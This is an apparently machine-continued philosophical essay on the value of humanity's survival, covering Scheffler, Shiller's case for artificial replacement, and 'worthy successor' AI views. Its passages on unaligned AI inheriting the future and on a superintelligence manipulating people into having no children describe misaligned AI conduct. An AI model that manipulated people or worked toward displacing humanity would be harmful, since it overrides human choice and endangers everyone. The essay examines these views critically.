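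We can try to remove these causes by supposing that reliable machines will care for the old, and that the last generation has known since childhood that it is the last, so nobody has spent thirty years on a plan that then collapses. (Scheffler considers the shock of changed expectations, but thinks it cannot account for all of the badness.) It is hard to believe that these people would have no interest in music, jokes or one another, though they would probably found fewer universities. They might also feel sad about being the last without thinking that their own lives were worse for it, as people can mourn a language they never spoke.

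If our activities had no value without successors, they would all be worthless, because humanity will end some day. The last generation's activities would be worthless, so they could not give value to the previous generation's, and so on back to us. Johnston compares this picture of life to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next. The usual reply, which Handfield adopts from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, is that our projects need people to continue them only for a substantial but finite time. If two centuries are enough, someone who dies a thousand years before the end loses nothing. But this also makes the conjecture more modest, because it then concerns only people who live near the end.

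### Do future people matter more to us than we do?

Scheffler claims that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He observes that everyone now alive will be dead before long and world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it, yet we would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe.

Hiller objects that people in the infertile world face both their own deaths and the loss of any successors. To compare these losses, we also need to know what people would think if they had no successors but did not die. The table uses Hiller's invented figures for how much we value each situation. "Living on indefinitely" means living for about as long as we would expect humanity to last.

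| | Later generations exist | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| People alive now die as usual | 10,000 | 100 |

Losing our indefinitely long lives reduces value by 1,000 if we still have successors, and losing our successors as well reduces it by another 9,900. These figures don't show that successors matter nearly ten times as much, because we don't have a figure for living on without successors. If that figure were 10,500, we would rather live on without successors than die and have them, and Scheffler's cases don't rule this out.

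Hiller gives the analogy of a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can survive losing the apples while she has the oranges, but losing the oranges too would kill her. This doesn't show that oranges are more valuable than apples, because if she had lost the oranges first, the same reasoning would make the apples more valuable.

Hiller suspects that most people would choose long lives for themselves and their friends over the existence of later generations, though he says only empirical research could settle the question. The evidence is mixed. Economists find that people heavily discount benefits to later generations, and our carbon emissions suggest the same. But psychologists have found evidence of what Erik Erikson called "generativity", a concern for those who come after us that tends to deepen with age.

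The objection to Scheffler's ranking seems decisive, but it is weaker against the idea that we care about future people at all. Hiller thinks it might undermine that idea too, since we might care about others only because our own lives are short. But that would not make our concern any less real, just as a man who would have been less close to his friends if his brother had lived does not care about them any less now.

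If people who lived on indefinitely without children would not despair, it is presumably because they could finish the research themselves and play their symphonies to one another. So our projects may need someone to carry them on, but not necessarily new people.

### Four reasons to worry, and a defence of beneficence

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler turns from how we would react if no more children were born to what reasons we have to care about future generations. Many philosophers base concern for the future on beneficence, the principle that we should do good for people in general, including those not yet born. Scheffler thinks this makes our concern look too much like a duty, and relies too heavily on sympathy to motivate us. He offers four other kinds of reason.

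Reasons of interest arise because many of our own activities are more valuable if humanity survives long after us. Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity, which makes the thought of its destruction painful, somewhat like the death of a loved one. Reasons of valuation concern all the other things we value that would disappear too, such as beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. Reasons of reciprocity come from mutual dependence. Future people depend on us for their existence and prospects, and if Scheffler is right, the value of our lives depends on them.

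Interest and reciprocity are less secure reasons than love and valuation, because Wolf's and Gray's doubts apply directly to the idea they rely on, that our activities lose value without successors. Love and valuation don't depend on that idea. A member of the last generation could find her own life entirely worthwhile and still hate the thought that nobody will ever sing again.

Hilary Greaves, co-author of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defends beneficence against Scheffler. She thinks reasons of interest sound like self-interest, and that it would be somewhat grotesque to care about the fate of quadrillions of people because it makes us feel better about our everyday lives. Scheffler rejects that reading, saying that we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to whatever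 made those people matter in the first place. She objects similarly to reasons of love and valuation, because telling people that they love humanity does not explain why they should.

Greaves also thinks Scheffler has made beneficence look narrower than it is. The central claim of a broadly utilitarian account is that history will be enormously better if future people exist and flourish. This gives everyone a reason to help bring this about, and one can accept that reason without treating it as a duty. Utilitarians also do not have to suppose that sympathy is the only motive. She suggests that future people matter, that we recognise this because we are fairly decent, and that our love of humanity and our satisfaction in working for posterity follow from it.

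Her complaint about love seems a little hasty. Scheffler distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it, which also involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. A woman who inherits her grandmother's rug has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for an equally fine rug in a shop. Her attachment gives her these reasons, at least if the rug is worth caring about. Love of humanity could work the same way. But it would not give any reasons to someone who lacked it, and it would not show whether the world is better with humanity in it, which is the question Greaves's account answers.

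But her answer depends on a disputed claim that Scheffler's reasons don't need. If human extinction harms nobody, beneficence counts against it only if creating happy people makes an outcome better, which many philosophers deny. Someone who is neutral about adding happy people can still love humanity and want there to be singing.

### Keeping what we have

Scheffler links our concern for the future to a disposition to conserve, although conservatives usually look to the past. Nobody can value a song without some wish for it to last, and most of what we value will last only if people in the future keep it going. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people have devised to preserve what they value beyond any one lifetime. He also thinks traditions make the future feel less like a gathering of strangers and more like a party one had to leave early.

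The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general version of this attitude in his essay *A Truth in Conservatism*. Suppose you own a carved chair worth 5 units of value. You could keep it and get a second chair worth 5, or destroy it and get one worth 10. Both options leave you with 10, so someone who wants only to maximise value has no preference. Cohen thinks we have some reason to keep the existing chair. In his view, we should regret the loss of a valuable thing even if something better replaces it, because we value the thing itself and not just the amount of value it contains. He allows that other considerations can outweigh this reason.

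If humanity is such a thing, Cohen's view gives us a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on how many happy people it will contain. The view would not give anyone a reason to create a species like ours on a planet that had never had one. This fits what many people seem to feel, since they would be horrified by human extinction but aren't troubled that Mars has no life.

Frick, who cites Cohen's essay, compares humanity's final value to that of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. He thinks this value lies in our distinctive capacities, including complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to make and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge. Appreciation is therefore part of what makes humanity worth keeping. But Frick values the continued existence of beings who can appreciate beautiful things, whereas Moore counted each episode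 of someone contemplating a beautiful thing as a good, so that more episodes would be better.

Frick's view allows the timing of lives to matter. In one possible history, a trillion happy people all live at once, and then humanity dies out. In another, a hundred generations of 10 billion equally happy people live one after another. If our reason to prevent extinction is that more happy people should exist, the two histories are equally good, because each contains a trillion lives. Frick can prefer the second, because his reason for sustaining humanity is not a reason to make it larger.

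Handfield considers a similar pair. One human population is about the size of New York's and dies out fairly soon, while the other is the size of Swindon's and lasts much longer. Each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer either. An individual's life may have a natural shape, so that dying at thirty-five is sad even for Mozart, but Handfield doubts that the history of a species has one. He seems right that mere duration is worth little. But a longer history might contain things that a shorter one cannot, such as a tradition that forty generations have added to. Frick's view is more attractive if such things are what make survival valuable.

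### How much is humanity worth?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any account of how much value humanity has in itself runs into problems. He thinks everyone should prefer extinction to an endless succession of miserable generations, and presumably also to generations whose lives are all not quite worth living. But he thinks survival is better than extinction if the lives are all barely worth living. He then imagines changing these lives, one at a time, into lives not quite worth living. At some point survival must stop being better than extinction.

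If only welfare counts, humanity's survival is exactly as good as its extinction when the good and bad lives balance. Suppose a million people will live, each with a welfare of 1 or −1. The total is zero if there are half a million of each. If humanity also has final value, survival should still be better than extinction when total welfare is slightly negative. Suppose that value is 1,000. Changing one life from 1 to −1 lowers total welfare by 2, so after 500 changes total welfare is −1,000 and survival is exactly as good as extinction. If humanity is worth 2,000, it takes 1,000 changes. Fanciullo thinks any choice between these figures would be arbitrary.

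A defender of final value could say that the value disappears as soon as total welfare is negative. This may be close to what Frick and Scheffler believe, since both want humanity to flourish and not merely to continue. But Fanciullo says that humanity's value would then matter only when total welfare is exactly zero, so it would amount to the difference that one barely good life makes. He also considers the reply that survival and extinction might be only imprecisely equal, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly tied, as may be true of Einstein's genius and Bach's. He answers that survival must still become definitely worse than extinction at some point, and that this point will be just as hard to justify.

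Having no exact figure is a much smaller problem than Fanciullo suggests. Most of us cannot say how many broken arms it would be worth suffering to save a cathedral, but we don't conclude that cathedrals are valuable only for the pleasure they give visitors. The welfare view places the change at zero, but it also relies on inexact judgements about how much pain cancels how much joy.

A value can be large even if it rarely changes whether survival ranks above extinction. Suppose future welfare would total 10, and preventing extinction would reduce the welfare of people alive today by 500. If only welfare counts, the sacrifice is not worth making. If humanity's survival is worth a further 1,000 whenever total welfare isn't negative, it clearly is. The main difficulty for this version is that the whole 1,000 can vanish when one person's life gets slightly worse, if that makes the total negative.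 Frick would do better to let the value shrink gradually as lives get worse, and to admit that he can't say exactly how fast.

### The last generation's reasons

Extinction is inevitable, so we can only delay it. Handfield thinks this changes how we should assess our reasons to prevent it. The philosopher James Lenman compares imminent extinction to the disappointment of a couple who hoped for children and find they cannot have any. Being the last generation is a real misfortune, but some generation has to suffer it, and Lenman says that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no very obvious difference which one does.

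The people who are about to suffer it can hardly be so detached. Handfield models each generation's welfare as

w = p + s

where p stands for the private goods that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and s for the shared goods it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Both can be negative. Suppose the tenth generation has private goods worth 50 and, if it is the last, no shared goods. If it has children who will continue its work, it gains 20. But conditions are getting worse, and the children's generation will have private goods of −60 and no successors of its own. The parents have a strong reason to go ahead, and the world will be worse by 40 if they do. Their children could then face the same choice.

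Handfield thinks that if our species lasts long enough, there will almost certainly come a time when impartial reasons favour ending it while the people alive still have powerful reasons of their own to continue it. This conflict arises only if life will be grim for every later generation, since otherwise better times might eventually make up for the bad ones. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and other stars will die too.

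Handfield concludes that the most important reasons to prolong our existence are partial ones. This is plausible for a generation that sees the end coming, but less so for us if, as he assumes, a population of people with sufficiently good lives makes the world better. A billion years of good lives could come before the grim ones, and their value might be far greater than anything our own projects would gain. To maintain that partial reasons matter most for now, he would have to rely on views he sets aside for the sake of argument, such as person-affecting ones.

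### What has to survive

Suppose scientists in the infertile world announce that they cannot restore human fertility but can build artificial children. How much of what the last generation feared losing would these children save?

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks that creating such offspring could save most of what would be lost if no more children were born. He imagines beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds himself a daughter. They would perceive the world much as we do and share many of our values and projects, but would be less vulnerable to disease. Danaher argues that Scheffler's cases give no special role to genes. A stranger's baby would cheer up people in the infertile world, so their despair does not come from lacking children of their own. He infers that what matters is the continued existence of beings who live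 and value things roughly as we do. Artificial offspring might even secure this better than human children, because they would be harder to wipe out. He thinks we could have both artificial and biological children.

Danaher says openly that artificial offspring matter, for his purposes, because they would make our present lives more meaningful. Greaves found this self-interested reading grotesque, and Scheffler disowned it. The self-interest is less of a problem than it might be, because the offspring could also be good for other reasons.

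Whether they would satisfy the last generation depends on why it wanted humanity to continue.

| Reason for wanting humanity to continue | What has to continue | Would artificial offspring be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Our projects need people to carry them on | The projects | Yes, if they adopted them |
| We value singing, friendship and jokes | Those activities | Probably, if they were conscious and enjoyed them |
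| Humanity's capacities have final value | Language, morality, and making and appreciating art | Yes, if they had those capacities |
| We love humanity | Whatever it is that we love | Only if we love more than the species |
| We feel kinship with our own kind | Human bodies as well as human abilities | No |

Consciousness matters to several of these answers. Danaher replies that we can only infer from behaviour that anyone else is conscious, so we should worry no more about whether artificial offspring who behave as we do have experiences than about whether our own grandchildren will. But we have more evidence about our grandchildren, who will have brains like ours and a shared evolutionary history. A machine built to behave like a person may do so for different reasons. It also would not be enough for the last generation to believe that its successors were conscious. As Danaher reports,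 Scheffler thinks a pill that made us believe in future generations would not preserve the value of our lives, because we want those generations to be real. By the same reasoning, we should want their enjoyment to be real.

Danaher also considers the objection that our values depend on our bodies. He answers that seeking knowledge, creating art and relieving suffering do not seem to need biology. That may be true of his examples, but people also want lullabies, wedding feasts and jokes about getting old to last. Beings who never slept, ate or aged might preserve these as historical records, as we preserve Sumerian hymns.

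Finneron-Burns would say that humanity had ended in the artificial children's world, because nobody there has a human body. Her definition also requires flourishing. She imagines a future in which everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government, and suspects that most people would not consider humanity to have survived. But it seems more natural to say that humanity had survived and lost much of what made its survival desirable. If the government fell after a century and people began to thrive, we would say that humanity had recovered, not that it had come back into existence.

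Culture, another part of her definition, has a better claim to matter. Finneron-Burns borrows a case from Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that any earlier one existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Handfield agrees that culture matters more than biology. He says that our welfare would not improve if unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to complete all our projects, but that cultural heirs of another species could benefit us. He would therefore have reason to welcome Danaher's offspring, provided we had taught them.

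A last possibility is that nothing in particular has to survive, as long as people approve of each change at the time. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's view that modifying our species until it was no longer *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, and might be very desirable, depending on what we became. Suppose parents in each generation improve their children slightly. One generation makes them need less sleep, another makes them grieve less, and another makes them less dependent on friends. After five hundred generations, their descendants do not grieve, love or sing. Each generation approved of its own change, but nobody was asked about all the changes together, and the first parents might have refused them. Handfield suggests that if our descendants' practices became hateful to us, our culture might in effect already be extinct. He thinks such sharp breaks between generations are unlikely,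 but five hundred small changes could lead to the same result without one.

Requiring the first generation to approve of the last would be too strict, however. We do many things that would have appalled people five thousand years ago, and some of the changes since then, such as the abolition of slavery, came about because people listened to moral reasons. If Frick is right about which capacities make humanity valuable, it matters whether our descendants changed by using those capacities and whether they still have them. For example, the parents who removed grief may well have acted from kindness, but their descendants could not understand a funeral.

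## Replacing humanity with better-off artificial beings

Danaher's artificial children would console a generation that could have no other children. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should prefer artificial children even if humans are still fertile. He thinks that once engineers can build beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should let our species die out and leave the planet's resources to them.

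### Shiller's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose.
2. We will be able to make them without the faults that spoil human lives.
3. If we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
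4. The land, energy and materials that sustain human beings would support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings, and the change need not cost us much.

The first premise covers much more than intelligence. The artificial successors Shiller imagines could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate the beauty of a theorem, so their world would not be a Disneyland without children. He admits that the claim that they would be conscious is controversial, and only sketches a defence of it. If signals between neurons control everything we do, and artificial neurons can send the same signals, then enough of them in the right arrangement would behave as we do. We think other animals have experiences because they behave like us and similar processes produce that behaviour, and Shiller would apply the same reasoning to machines.

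Shiller supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. We grow old and ill, want things we can't have, act against our own interests and treat one another cruelly. He thinks our artificial successors needn't inherit any of this and could be wise, loyal, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

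These premises are harder to combine than they seem. The evidence that an artificial mind is conscious is strongest when it closely copies a human brain, but a close copy would inherit our tempers and our hopeless desires. Each change to the human design may make the successor's life better, but it also makes us less sure that the successor is conscious.

Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle. Much of its appeal comes from the more widely accepted principle that we should not improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it seems wrong to get rich by heating the climate. But heating the climate also changes who is born, so it may not make anyone in the hotter world worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. Anyone who objects to it on behalf of future people has to compare one possible population with another.

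Shiller thinks people who accept such comparisons should accept beneficence too. Suppose our choice will produce either a population with a welfare of 40 each or a different population with a welfare of 70 each. Neither choice would raise or lower anyone's welfare, so a rule against bringing about the worse population is also a rule in favour of bringing about the better one.

A critic could answer that the future has a default course, and that making it worse than the default is more serious than failing to make it better. Shiller considers this in a footnote and doubts that there is a default when everything depends on what we choose. That may be right about many policies, but it is less convincing about reproduction, because people will go on having children if nobody adopts a plan.

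Shiller also argues that if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything, because nearly every large policy harms some future people. This shows that benefits can outweigh harms, but not that we have to make sacrifices to produce benefits. For example, a new railway's usefulness can justify its noise even if nobody had a duty to build it.

Shiller compares his view to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which is that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks it doesn't matter morally that an artificial child would be made of silicon. But a being designed by engineers for no couple in particular may not be one of the children a couple could have. Shiller doesn't rely on Savulescu's principle, though, partly because his own principle also covers all later generations. A utopia that lasted indefinitely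 would be a much stronger reason to make the change than one happier child.

### How voluntary extinction would work

Shiller's conclusion is milder than the phrase "engineer our own extinction" suggests. He claims only that stepping aside would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do so, and allows that people may have a right to human children if they want them. He does not propose to force anyone, and nobody would have to die early. Humanity could disappear within a single generation, or shrink as each generation had far fewer children than the last. The last humans need not be lonely, he says, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring.

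Within these limits, humanity might not die out. Suppose that 99% of 8 billion people choose artificial children, and that the other 80 million keep having four human children per couple. Their numbers would double every generation, reaching 10 billion after seven generations, or about two hundred years. The artificial population could prevent this by denying them land and energy, but that would come close to using force.

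Shiller's principle also requires only that our loss be small compared with the benefit to future generations. This protects humans less than it seems to, because if the successors could flourish for a billion years, almost any loss to a few generations of humans would be comparatively small.

Persuasion raises a further problem if the successors do the persuading. Torres imagines an artificial superintelligence that talks everyone into having no children. If it used good arguments and nobody felt pressure to agree, equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, since dying out would harm nobody. But Torres also mentions the suggestion that such a machine could have a "superpower" for social manipulation. People it persuaded to have no children might feel they had chosen freely, and it would be hard to show afterwards that they had.

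### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller considers the objection that imperfect lives are deeper ones. He accepts that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that human beings happen to have just the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. And if some imperfections do improve lives, engineers could create successors that age, gamble or have bad luck in love, in whatever amounts were best for them.

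This answers the objection but creates a new one. Suppose a woman has struggled with a stammer all her life and is proud of having mastered it. Then she learns that her designers gave it to her so that she could have the satisfaction of mastering it. She would have a complaint against them that nobody can have against evolution.

Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it may be much easier to start again, because the human body was not designed for easy repair and many of our faults come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. This doesn't seem a strong reason for replacement if the future is long. If improving humans took five hundred years longer, that would be a small delay in a future of a million years.

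Shiller adds that even perfect humans would need space, property and food, so artificial beings could use the same resources much more efficiently. This efficiency matters if we want as many good lives as possible. But if the population were fixed at 10 billion, all living well, it is hard to see why needing fewer resources would make the future much better, unless something else needed them. The third premise requires improving the welfare of future generations, not making them larger, so the efficiency argument seems to depend on something like the total view.

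The last objection is that humans make the world more diverse, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical artificial beings used up the whole Earth. But humans are fairly similar to one another, and engineers could create a far greater variety of minds. He also thinks it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety. And since humans have destroyed so much natural diversity, a world where artificial beings used some of the land and returned the rest to nature would be better than the one we are heading for.

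That last reply is in tension with one of his footnotes, where he says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible. This thesis is that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals lead desperate lives and artificial beings could use the resources better. If the stronger thesis is true, the return of the forests is not much of an advantage.

Shiller also says we could keep small human communities for the sake of diversity. A few thousand people on an island might satisfy someone who wants humans to survive for the same reason she wants pandas to survive, but would not satisfy someone who wants humanity to keep making its own discoveries and deciding its own future.

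### Heirs, corporations and a torch

Other people want successors for reasons that do not require the successors' lives to be better than ours. Lavazza and Vilaça want them as insurance against extinction. The alternative is then a world with nobody in it, so the successors' lives would only need to be worth living. But building successors can make extinction more likely. Suppose it would raise humanity's chance of dying out early from 10% to 12%. If the successors would survive whatever killed us, but would add nothing if we survived, building them would be worthwhile only if their future would be worth more than a sixth of ours.

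The AI researcher Paul Christiano has asked when it would be good for an unaligned AI, one that does not share human preferences, to inherit the future. Some people think of AIs as our children and are inclined to wish them well whatever they want. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton asking whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to companies, in which case we would imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

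Matthew Barnett, who quotes Christiano in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, is more hopeful. He points out that a trivial goal need not make a life worthless. A man who longs for a luxury watch may get satisfaction from buying one, and a conscious machine might get as much from making a paperclip. AIs that learn from human writing will probably also absorb many of our ideas about what is worth having. Barnett's view is plausible if satisfaction is what makes a life go well. On Susan Wolf's view, contented paperclip-makers would be more like Sisyphus drugged to enjoy rolling his stone, whose life is satisfying but not meaningful.

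Barnett also doubts that AIs with human preferences would create more happy minds than AIs without them. Few people are total utilitarians, and most want comfort for themselves and their families rather than a universe full of conscious beings. He thinks economic efficiency would mainly determine whether the machines doing the work are conscious in either case. But if there were trillions of such machines, even a weak human preference for happy workers over miserable ones could make a great difference.

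Christiano does not think every unaligned successor would be worthless. He imagines people simulating the Earth until a civilisation evolves in the simulation, then showing its members the real world and handing it over. Nobody would have designed these beings to share our preferences, but they might have art and friendship anyway. We could also test whether they would do the same for another civilisation in our position. Compared with a project of our own that carried a 10% risk of extinction, handing over the world would be better in expectation if their future were worth more than 90% of ours.

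Christiano calls this strategy implausible, and it would also be hard to justify. Simulated people who were not conscious would be poor successors. If they were conscious, they would presumably go through wars and famines like those in our history, and the experimenters might have to run the simulation many times.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for what he calls a "worthy successor". According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame, with humanity as the torch that now carries it. He asked whether we should let AI take over if it could carry the flame further and experience kinds of bliss and value that we cannot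 imagine.

Faggella's torch comparison is a better argument for creating conscious AI than for giving up on humanity, because lighting one torch from another doesn't put the first one out. To show that humanity should give way to AI, he would also need to argue that there are too few resources for both. Shiller does argue this, on the grounds that resources are finite, but a universe of billions of galaxies may have enough for both.

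The symposium's audience, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, did not all want the same thing. One biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through the change. A researcher at a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. A library can outlast its authors in much the same sense, even if no one is left to read it. The symposium is not evidence that such views are common. Faggella told a guest who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was "probably the only room in the country" where the guest's view was in the minority.

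### What successors would need

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander tries to say which successors to humanity would be acceptable. He imagines a good case in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, build monuments, quarrel about politics and remember us fondly. They also make art, though it may baffle us as much as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. In the bad case, a cloud of tiny machines turns everything into paperclips, including the records of human history.

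Alexander's main requirement is that the AIs be conscious, because a future without consciousness might have no value. He would also be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. He says little about why, but one possible reason is that a single galaxy-sized mind might be extremely happy and still have nobody to love. He also wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to study physics, but music may be an accidental product of the human brain, and a machine built for one purpose might have no use for it.

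Many people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He compares it to implanting guns in people's arms, which surgeons could do but which would be a terrible idea, and rewiring every part of a brain would be much harder. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but human help no longer adds anything. Alexander expects any similar period for cyborgs to be over before anyone can build them. If so, some rich people might still merge with AI, but they would lag behind the AIs.

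Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the usual name for Faggella's position hides how many people have a similar aim. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to supplant our species, as long as these posthumans are transformed versions of human beings. The difference matters to people alive now because, if they could become posthuman and remain the same people, they would get the long, healthy lives that Shiller's plan gives to others. But people who refused to change would have the same reason to worry about either plan.

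Torres also objects to Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal as "digital eugenics", a term from the physicist Max Tegmark. Shiller's argument resembles eugenics in one respect, since he ranks kinds of beings by how well their lives go and hopes that the lower-ranked kind will stop having children. But much of what made eugenics terrible was the coercion, which Shiller rules out. Someone who objects even to a voluntary version needs a different reason, such as that an ordinary human life is good enough to pass on even if a better kind is possible.

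### Taking humanity's side

Alexander would still feel some resistance even if the AIs met all his requirements. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks we should fight them anyway, because we have rights to life, liberty and property, and aliens who would violate those rights are not as superior as they think. This is a good reason to resist an invasion, but it is not an objection to successors who wait for us to die out.

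Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know our history well and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thinks the only question left then is which side we are on, though some people might think we should help the aliens if they are right.

His claim is about what matters to us rather than to the cosmos, a distinction Finneron-Burns borrows from him. He thinks the universe has no point of view, so we aren't making a mistake about human beings' cosmic importance when we care more about them. He doesn't see where an ethical outlook could start except from what matters to us.

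However, his visitors want to remove people who already exist, and Shiller does not. A woman who refuses to go with the visitors is defending herself and her neighbours. If she objects to a future in which her great-grandchildren's generation is artificial, she is not defending anyone in particular. She may well feel loyal to humanity as something that continues from one generation to the next, but that loyalty is more like Scheffler's love of humanity than like self-defence.

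Some people compare this loyalty to love of one's family. Few of us would want our brothers and sisters to stay childless so that kinder and cleverer strangers could have their share of the world. We can feel this way without thinking that our relatives are better than other people or expecting anyone else to prefer them. The comparison is a good reply to Shiller's suggestion that no weighty reason supports our attachment, because a mother has a reason to look after her son even if she has no theory of value.

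But most people's attachment to their families comes from a shared life, and nobody shares a life with 8 billion people. Families can also grow to include adopted children who share none of their parents' genes, and grandparents usually come to love them. If people brought up artificial children, the same sort of love might develop, and the comparison with family would then support artificial children as well as human ones.

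### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. According to a story Alexander quotes, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Shiller compares our attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

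Barnett calls it speciesist to care about preserving the human species over and above the people alive now, because this rules out, even in principle, that a civilisation of unaligned AIs could be equally valuable. He adds that people with this attitude would accept a century's delay in curing ageing, and billions of early deaths, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The example doesn't show much about speciesism, because Bostrom's total utilitarian, who has no special interest in our species, would accept a delay of ten million years for the same reduction.

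Williams thought the comparison with racism fails. Racists usually feel the need to give some further reason, such as a false claim about other people's intelligence, because hardly anyone would accept "he is white" as a reason for anything. But "she is a human being" seems a perfectly good reason to rescue someone. This difference is real, but it might only show how widely people share the prejudice, since "he is one of us" has also sounded like a good reason in some societies.

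A simpler defence is that having human children doesn't deprive any artificial being of anything, as long as no such beings exist. But suppose equally sentient machines did exist, and they shut down for lack of power while humans kept nearly all the electricity for heating swimming pools. If the humans' only reason was that the machines were not human, it would be fair to accuse them of speciesism. It would also be fair to accuse someone who thought that a machine's agony mattered less than an equally bad human agony.

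Shiller can say that the artificial future would be better, which requires no complaint on behalf of beings who don't exist. Loyalty doesn't seem to make that claim false. If a mother runs into a burning house and saves her daughter instead of two strangers, many people think she has done nothing wrong, but few of them think the world is better because two people died instead of one. Similarly, partiality might make it permissible to keep having human children without making a human future the best outcome.

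Such permissions usually have limits. The mother would be much harder to defend if she let a million strangers die, and an artificial future might be a million times better than ours. But beings who are never created lose nothing, unlike the strangers, who would lose their lives, so the permission to remain human is easier to defend, at least for people who don't think we owe it to anyone to create happy beings.

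Williams would not have accepted this answer. He could say that every point of view is somebody's, so there is no impartial ranking that stays the same whatever our loyalties. But our own point of view can include concern for welfare wherever it occurs. Someone might love humanity and still believe, from a human point of view, that a world of wise and joyful machines would be better than a world of unhappy people.

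Each side also tries to explain away the other's view. Shiller thinks attachment to our own existence biases us against his conclusion. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes support for replacement to the discomfort of building a technology that might be disastrous, which makes people receptive to stories in which working on AI makes them heroes. Both explanations may be true of many people, but neither settles whether replacement would be good.

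### Deciding without knowing whether they are conscious

Shiller assumes that the successors will be conscious. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt this, and especially to doubt that we could ever know, but points out that if we later found out that such beings were conscious, we would still face the moral question of whether to step aside. We may also have to answer that question before we find out whether they are conscious.

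Suppose a human future would be worth *h*, and a future run by artificial beings would be worth *a* if they were conscious and nothing if they were not. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, replacing humanity has the higher expected value only if *pa* is greater than *h*.

| Probability that the successors are conscious | Their future must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times the human future |
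| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

How hard it would be for a future to be ten times as good as ours depends on the axiology. On the total view, it may be easy. If each artificial being had the same welfare as a human and used a thousandth of the resources, their future would be worth a thousand times ours. Even with a 10% chance that they were conscious, it would be worth 100 times ours in expectation. On the average view, the number of beings doesn't matter. If we consider only the lives in the two futures, the average artificial life would have to be more than ten times as good as the average human life, and it is hard to imagine what such a life would be like.

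The result also depends on the assumption that unconscious successors are worth nothing. If their welfare or achievements made their future worth half as much as ours, a conscious future would need to be only 5.5 times as good as ours, instead of 10, at a 10% chance of consciousness. Erler's doubts about the value of a world without consciousness are a reason to value it at less than half as much as ours.

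Consciousness could also make things worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors are conscious, and that a conscious future would be three times as good as ours. Replacement is then worth 1.5*h*, which is more than *h*, the value of keeping humanity. But if there is a one in five chance that conscious successors would be miserable, and their misery would be as bad as their happiness would have been good, the expected value of replacement falls to 0.9*h*, and keeping humanity becomes the better choice.

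The simple comparison also leaves out the permanence of extinction. If we keep having children, we can still replace ourselves later, but if we die out and our successors turn out not to be conscious, nobody will be left to notice.

In the example with a 50% chance of consciousness and no risk of misery, replacing ourselves now has an expected value of 1.5*h*. If we wait and eventually learn from research whether the machines are conscious, then half the time we replace ourselves and get 3*h*, and half the time we stay and get *h*, so the average is 2*h*. A thousand years of research would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so the delay would reduce the expected value very little.

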